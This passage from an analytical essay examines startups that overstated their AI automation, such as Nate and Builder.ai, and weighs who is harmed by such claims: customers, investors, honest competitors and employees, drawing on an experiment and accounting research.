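One possible reason is that customers who expected a program and got a person may not feel cheated, and may even think the service was better. By contrast, someone who paid for an artist's drawing and received a generated image didn't get what they paid for. If so, Nate's shoppers had little reason to be angry as long as their sneakers arrived, but its investors had put their money into the automation.

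The experiment can't rule out a small backlash against false claims of AI. With about 100 people in each group, it would often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but could matter to a business. Participants also read about a company they had never dealt with, and what they say they would buy may differ from what they actually buy. Still, the result gives a startup little reason to expect customers to punish it for overstating its AI.

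### Honest competitors and employees

Podolsky, the prosecutor in Saniger's case, said that such deception also "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs" and slows the progress of AI. He gave no evidence for this, and the overall figures don't show it. AI startups were still raising money at higher valuations than other startups after the charges against Joonko, AllHere, SKAEL and Nate became public.

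Harm to direct competitors is more plausible, and it would happen before anyone exposes the lie. Suppose an honest shopping app had told the same funds in 2020 that its software completed 20% of orders. That might have been excellent for the time, but it would have looked weak next to Saniger's claim of 93% to 97%. The honest founder might have raised less, or closed, without learning why. Researchers could look for this by comparing funding for a fraudulent startup's closest rivals with funding for similar companies in other markets, before and after the fraud came out.

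Employees often lose the most relative to what they have. TechSpot reports that GameOn's staff sometimes went unpaid, while prosecutors allege that the Beckmans spent more than $4 million of investors' money on themselves. Startup workers can also lose their stock options, and with only one employer, they usually can't spread that risk as a fund does.

Accounting researchers Jung Ho Choi and Brandon Gipper compared US workers at companies that the SEC had accused of serious misreporting with similar workers elsewhere. Workers at the accused companies were more likely to leave their jobs afterward, and they earned less. These companies tended to hire during the fraud and shrink once it ended, so some workers had joined a business whose reported growth was not real.

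If the government is right that Saniger hid the automation rate from Nate's employees, most of them couldn't have known it. A later employer who sees "Nate" on a résumé can't easily tell them from the few who did. Builder.ai's engineers had the same problem because of a false rumor.
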